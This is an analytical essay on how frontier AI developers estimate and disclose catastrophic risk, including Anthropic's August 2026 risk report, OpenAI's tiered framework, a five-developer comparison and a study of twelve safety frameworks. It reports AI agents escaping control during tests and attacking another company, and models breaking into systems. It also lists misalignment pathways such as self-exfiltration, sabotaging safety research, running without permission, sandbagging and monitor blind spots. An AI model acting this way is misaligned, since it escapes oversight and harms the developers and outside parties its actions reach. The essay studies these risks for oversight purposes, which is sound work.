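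Almost any disaster looks predictable afterwards. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how an obscure nineteenth-century war had ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who didn't know did. It is therefore fairer to judge what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen by what they had seen at the time. By 27 June they knew that agents in a test were using an improvised message board and had found a way to move through the network. They could therefore have foreseen that agents would escape again, though it was less obvious that hundreds of them would attack another company.

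The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has yet ruled on the claim, and the two figures may reflect different definitions. If they are comparable, estimates of how often such incidents happen based on the public record would be too low by a factor of about three.

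The lawsuit could discourage developers from looking for near misses, since each one they record could later help prove that a disaster was foreseeable. METR also worried that its investigation might deter other companies from inviting outsiders in. American aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 with a confidential reporting system. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could offer something similar, as long as it doesn't protect a developer that finds a serious problem and continues anyway.

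### Anthropic's change of rating

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The incidents were the break-ins during tests that Anthropic found only when the OpenAI case prompted it to search its records.

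One of the incidents dated from January, the month before Anthropic published its previous risk report. The evidence for a higher rating therefore existed in February, but nobody at the company had found it. This part of the change corrects the old estimate and doesn't show that the models became more dangerous between February and August. Readers can't tell from the new rating alone how much of the change is a correction.

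The other revision, which followed from the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters, was entirely a correction. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, says that Anthropic retroactively changed its verdict on known chemical and biological weapons, to a level no higher than "low". The added risk may have been small, because the gap affected contractors and not the general public. To judge whether it was small, readers would need a calculation like the one the NRC makes for a broken safeguard, including how many people had unfiltered access and what a later search of their conversations found.

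In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, and comes away slightly more optimistic, assuming the company did not leave out the worst. That response is fair, because if readers punish every admission, developers will make fewer of them, and readers will mistake the lack of admissions for safety.

A change from "very low" to "low" still gives readers very little information about how much the estimated risk changed. Anthropic thought the risk had risen in April but kept the same rating, then raised the rating one step in August. A reader who followed only the ratings would miss the April increase, even if it was larger than the August one.

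The invented grid estimate has the same problem. If "low" covered everything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, the near miss would raise the estimate nearly fivefold without changing the rating, while a tiny increase from 1 in 1,010 to 1 in 990 would change it. Risk names can also change between editions. Anthropic assessed "sabotage" in February and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August, so it should state whether both ratings cover the same events.

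### When to revise, and how

Developers should decide in advance which events will make them revise an estimate. Reasonable triggers include:

- a near miss with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, on the developer's own figures;
- the discovery that a safeguard in the disclosure was not working;
- an incident that followed a route missing from the published scenarios;
- a serious near miss at another developer with similar models or safeguards.

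The last trigger would have made Anthropic's search automatic. The EU's code already lists near misses, including those involving similar models, as reasons to update a report. California's law is narrower. Most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

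A developer needs a complete record of incidents to use these triggers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases to find out what motives drove them and how training produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. The log should include warnings that staff dismissed, since the alert of 27 June would otherwise have looked like a case OpenAI had resolved.

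Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That is too slow after a serious incident, although Anthropic sometimes updates a rating when it releases a model. OpenAI announced its involvement a day after discovering it and published a full report five weeks later, so faster revision is possible. A developer could announce within three days that an estimate is under review, publish a provisional figure within 30 days, and replace it when the investigation ends. The provisional figure may be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the motive seems to have been, so the developer should date each version and keep the old ones online.

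Constant small revisions would make the important ones hard to notice. The developer could save minor changes for the next regular report and publish an early revision only if the estimate at least doubles or crosses the risk tolerance.

The revision should show the old, corrected and current estimates side by side. Suppose that after the near miss in the invented grid example, the developer repairs its filters and outside testers confirm that they work. The developer then lowers its estimate of the chance that its reasoning is wrong from 34% to 20%.

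| | Published in January | January estimate, corrected after the near miss | June estimate, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in 10,000 of the blackout per year | 15 | 72 | 44 |
| Plausible range | 6 to 105 | 10 to 690 | 8 to 400 |
| Chance that the reasoning is wrong | 5% | 34% | 20% |
| Chance of the blackout per year if it is wrong | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the developer left out the first column, it could truthfully announce that it had cut the risk by almost 40%, and few readers would realise that the new estimate was three times the one it published in January. The middle column shows that the developer had underestimated the danger from the start. Readers who didn't see it might think the model had become more dangerous since January.

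## Judging a disclosure: how current documents measure up

The grid developer's June revision shows the old, corrected and current estimates together, so readers can see how wrong the first one was. Readers of real disclosures usually have to work out for themselves what is missing. The ten questions in this table follow the order in which a developer would prepare a disclosure.

| Question | Pass | Fail |
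|---|---|---|
| What is the event? | A harm that outsiders would recognise, such as a week-long regional blackout | "The model could enable cyberattacks" |
| How severe must it be? | A number of deaths or an amount of damage | "Severe harm" |
| What period and which models? | "The next twelve months, for all our current models" | No period |
| How likely is it? | A number, a range or an upper bound | "Low", with no definition |
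| How good is the evidence? | A separate statement of confidence, with reasons | "We are confident that the risk is low" |
| What does the estimate assume? | A list of assumptions, and what happens to the estimate if each is wrong | A list of tests followed by a conclusion |
| How might an adversary adapt? | An estimate that allows for attackers who switch routes and models that recognise tests | The success rate of one filter |
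| What has the developer withheld? | Marked gaps, with reasons and the names of those who saw the full text | Gaps that readers can't see |
| What are the warning signs? | A threshold, who will hear about it and what they should do | "We will continue to monitor" |
| What has changed? | Old, corrected and current estimates side by side | A new rating in place of the old one |

Readers can check a disclosure that passes, but the risk it describes may still be unacceptable. The rewritten grid statement would pass on the event, severity, period and likelihood, but the risk it describes is about seven times the British guideline.

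### Five developers compared

The next table applies the questions to five developers. For Anthropic, it covers the August risk report and version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. For OpenAI, it covers version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The other columns cover voluntary frameworks that Google DeepMind published in September 2025 and that Meta and Amazon published in February 2025. Readers may want to check whether a newer document, written for California's law, fills a gap.

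| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Partly: eight broad pathways | Partly: examples for each tier | Partly: capability levels | Partly: named outcomes | Partly: capability thresholds |
| Severity | Partly: comparisons | Pass: deaths and dollars | Fail: no figure | Fail: no figure | Fail: no figure |
| Period | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
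| Likelihood | Fail: words only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Confidence | Partly: lists limitations | Partly: calls some tiers exploratory | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Assumptions | Pass: numbered claims | Partly: criteria for tracking a risk | Partly: reasons for each level | Partly: threat scenarios | Fail: little reasoning |
| Adversary | Partly: models that hide abilities | Partly: models that underperform on purpose | Partly: models that undermine control | Partly: attackers' skill | Partly: attackers' skill |
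| Withheld material | Partly: gives reasons, but withholds key evidence | Partly: warns of redactions | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Warning signs | Partly: thresholds for its own use | Partly: thresholds, some public notice | Partly: thresholds, may tell governments | Partly: thresholds for its own use | Partly: thresholds for its own use |
| Revision | Partly: corrects old ratings, in words | Partly: dated versions | Partly: dated versions | Partly: dated versions | First version |

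The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because only its column includes a risk report. Some of the "partly" verdicts are also debatable. But all five developers clearly fail on the period and the likelihood, so an electricity company couldn't learn from these documents how likely any of the models is to cause a blackout.

When a risk assessment doesn't state the time period it covers, a list of the models it covers can partly make up for the omission. In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) said its conclusions also applied to Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and described when they would apply to a future model. Readers could therefore tell when the assessment was out of date.

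Meta's framework comes closest to describing events. It starts from outcomes, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected company's network, and works back to the abilities an attacker would need. But Meta's highest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" such an attack. If a competitor released an equally capable model, Meta's model might no longer meet the threshold, even though the attack would be no less likely.

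Anthropic's record on redactions is mixed. It marks and explains the gaps in its own reports, but outside reviewers can't always publish the evidence that persuaded them. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing. They still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

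### How Anthropic's misalignment analysis works

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is the most detailed argument any of these developers has published about a catastrophic risk. It covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, called Model 2, that only Anthropic uses.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations would cause despite safeguards. According to the definitions quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The computation doesn't have to be observable. Internal scheming counts even if the model gives a harmless answer, but an honest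 mistake does not.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three types:

- **Known** misalignment is any kind that the company has reason to think exists.
- **Unknown pervasive** misalignment would affect the model's behaviour in many situations, so training or testing should give people a chance to notice it.
- **Unknown context-dependent** misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

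For each type, the risk is the product of three factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent

This table shows how Anthropic rates the factors and which of its numbered claims supports each rating.

| Type | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
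| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

The empty rating could matter more than all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that known misalignment is certain and would cause 1,000 deaths a year without safeguards, context-dependent misalignment has a 5% chance and would cause 100,000 deaths, and pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance and would cause 10 million deaths. Suppose also that safeguards prevent 90% of the deaths in the first two cases and 60% in the third. The expected deaths are then 100, 500 and 40,000, so pervasive misalignment accounts for over 98% of the total. Anthropic may reasonably have thought that nobody could estimate the missing figure, but without it, readers can't tell whether a "very low" chance is low enough.

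### The eight pathways

Anthropic limits the calculation to misalignment that arises by accident in training and leads to catastrophe by one of eight pathways. The model could:

1. do poor work across much of the company's safety research;
2. sabotage particular safety projects;
3. hide flaws in code that a future misaligned model could use;
4. corrupt the training data of future models;
5. copy itself outside the company and operate on its own;
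6. keep running inside the company without permission;
7. undermine research at other major AI developers;
8. undermine decisions in major governments.

Two more claims address the remaining risks. Claim 7 is that these pathways sufficiently cover how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects Claim 7. Anthropic wrote its arguments with these eight pathways in mind, so its success in answering them is weak evidence about a ninth that nobody has thought of. He compares this to judging a system only on questions its designers had already seen. He also objects that Anthropic considers only harm a model intends. In OpenAI's July incident, much of the damage, including damage to the company's own training process, was a side effect of agents pursuing something else.

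Anthropic could answer that any route to catastrophe would probably require a model to take many harmful actions unnoticed, so evidence that models are bad at hiding their actions also counts against routes nobody has listed. This is a good answer for a model that plots in secret, but a weaker one for harmful side effects. A model that doesn't think it is doing anything wrong has no reason to hide, and the danger is that the harm goes unnoticed because nobody is looking for it.

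### Evidence and judgement in the argument

The evidence is strongest for known misalignment. Anthropic has transcripts of models breaking into real systems during tests, and researchers can examine and rerun them. In one case, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic argues that the misconduct was narrow because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout. That supports a low estimate of the harm so far, but it takes more judgement to conclude that such a model's misconduct would stay narrow if its task gave it access to something dangerous.

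The claim that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely rests on four arguments:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it.
- When researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, its misconduct was easy to spot.
- The training process probably didn't produce it.
- Anthropic's tests of the new models' behaviour didn't find it.

The second and fourth arguments draw on experiments, while the third is mostly a judgement about how training works. From each argument alone, Anthropic concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so it needs the combination to reach "very unlikely". How much the combination adds depends on whether the arguments could fail together. Suppose the chance of severe pervasive misalignment was 20% before considering this evidence, and each argument cuts the odds to a third. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to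 about 0.3%. If all four would fail for the same reason, they count as only one, and the chance is still about 8%. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, since at least two of the arguments depend on models being unable to hide much.

For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic relies more on past experience and on its view that current models aren't capable enough to complete all the steps to a catastrophe, and it admits to being less confident here. A model that misbehaves only in rare conditions has fewer chances to cause harm, which supports Anthropic's case. But Mowshowitz points out that the model might misbehave when it is confident nobody is testing it, a condition that would be rare in a laboratory and common everywhere else.

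Claim 5, that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from these two types, combines measurement with judgement. Anthropic argues that a model would have to make many attempts, that monitoring would cover some of them and catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the harm. If a model needs 20 attempts and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all 20 is only about 1%. But with an added 10% chance that the model has found a blind spot where monitoring catches nothing, that rises to about 11%. Anthropic can measure how often its monitors catch a known kind of misconduct, but it can only estimate the chance of a blind spot.

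In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, challenges the assumption that staff would notice. The office notes that, by Anthropic's own account, one break-in went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. The company could fairly reply that this was a test with an outside partner's software, which everyone believed had no internet access, and that ordinary internal work is monitored more closely. Even so, the incident shows that staff may miss what a model does when they are mistaken about where it can act, and the calculation leaves out that possibility.

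Claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from undetected, pervasive misalignment, rests almost entirely on judgement. Mowshowitz disagrees with it, because if the company has missed something so widespread, its safeguards have probably missed it too. But some safeguards don't depend on detection. A model that can't reach the internet or copy its own weights can't escape. Anthropic also claims little here and relies mainly on the low chance that such misalignment exists.

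Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" for the total risk, and that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. But it rates the risk from deliberate misalignment, one part of that total, as "low". As Mowshowitz notes, the total could never have been "very low", because a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic may have been using the word loosely in Claim 8.

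Despite these problems, the numbered claims let critics say exactly where they disagree. Mowshowitz agrees that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but he disputes Claims 6 and 7 and is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

### Why a capability tier is not a likelihood

OpenAI organises its Preparedness Framework around what a model can do. It has two tiers: "High" for a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for one that could create unprecedented new routes. In AI research, for example, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant.

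Each risk tier in OpenAI's framework triggers action. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, explains that a model rated High for cyberattacks needs stronger security, and needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it to outsiders. It adds that the framework did not yet specify the response to a Critical model, though outsiders would most want to know the response at that tier.

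Tiers have advantages. A developer can test a capability before release, but not the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It can also decide in advance what each tier requires, which makes it harder to argue for an exception later. But the tier covers only one of the things that determine how likely the harm is. In the invented grid example, the yearly likelihood also depends on how many groups try, whether the filters stop them and how well the grid operator defends itself. This table compares three situations.

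| Situation | Attempt | Defeats safeguards | Breaks into grid | Severe harm | Yearly likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model with filters | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Same model, twice as many attempts | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weaker model without filters | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1 in 1,000 |

If attempts double, the strong model's risk doubles but its tier stays the same. Nothing stops criminals from using the weaker model, so it is twice as dangerous as the strong one, yet it might be in a lower tier. A hospital that used the tier to measure risk would therefore prepare for the wrong model.

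A developer can also struggle to tell which tier a model is in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. "Cannot rule out" is no more precise here than in the IPCC's sea-level projection, but electricity companies learned early that such a model might be coming, and Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release as a result.

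The two companies' approaches would work better together. OpenAI could use its tiers as the starting point for an estimate like the one in the table, and Anthropic could attach tests to more of its claims so that readers know what result would overturn those claims.

### The study of twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and weighted some more heavily than others. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a developer can dispute any score.

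Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a developer that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median.

| Area | Median | Score from copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including scenarios | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
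| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The second row matters most for disclosure. A developer with poor governance could improve a great deal by copying its competitors, but no developer does risk analysis well enough for others to gain much by copying it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. On scenarios, most scored close to zero for committing to look for risks they hadn't already identified.

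Stelling and colleagues also found that developers often write that they "may consider" an important step, such as a pause in development. This wording matters more now that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, because the state would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to consider something.

The scores have limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They are based on companies' documents rather than their practices, so a company with careful staff but a short document would score badly. They also record whether a commitment exists without judging how good it is. The benchmark comes from a risk management framework that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier that year, so the percentages show how closely developers follow one particular ideal. The low scores for estimates are still convincing, because a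 reader can confirm them by looking for a number.

Since the study, Anthropic has begun publishing risk reports, which contain much of the reasoning that the study found missing from frameworks, and developers have written compliance documents for the new laws. The study also found independent oversight largely absent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR access similar to its employees', and that METR would publish its assessments. This is a substantial improvement, although METR's October assessment shows that outside evaluators can see a great deal that they are unable to publish.

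The researchers had also warned that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. Anthropic now publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its policy, so readers can see what changed. In May 2026, for example, it revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that looked harmless, any leading developer would change the threshold. A marked-up copy would show readers that change but wouldn't stop the developer from making it.

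### Whether the frameworks claim too much

A more basic criticism is that no developer knows enough to write such a framework. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued that existing frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. If a developer promises to strengthen its safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, the plan works only if tests reveal the crossing in time, the safeguards are ready and they are good enough. Even if each condition independently has a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three is only 73%, which is too low when failure could kill everyone.

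Developers largely accept that they can't be precise. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". By August it had become less confident in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Developers argue that a rough threshold still makes them look for danger and prepare for it, and that a precise one would be arbitrary. If they waited until the science was ready, they would have no framework while the models kept improving.

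This is a good defence of rough thresholds but a weaker defence of reassuring ratings. METR (2026) found an example in Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research "very low". Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff, which METR thought showed little because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the rating, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. The rating was probably right, but the evidence Anthropic had published didn't justify its confidence.

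Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consider what a developer should do about a promise it doesn't expect to keep. When Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, they concluded that it was better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company wouldn't follow. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

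They are right that a false promise is worse than none, because regulators and customers may rely on it. But honesty about a promise doesn't answer MIRI's objection that the models may be too dangerous to build under any current framework. A developer that admits it can't measure a risk gives readers a reason for more caution, and they can fairly ask what it did differently as a result. OpenAI, for example, slowed the release of Astra in August when its tests were inconclusive.
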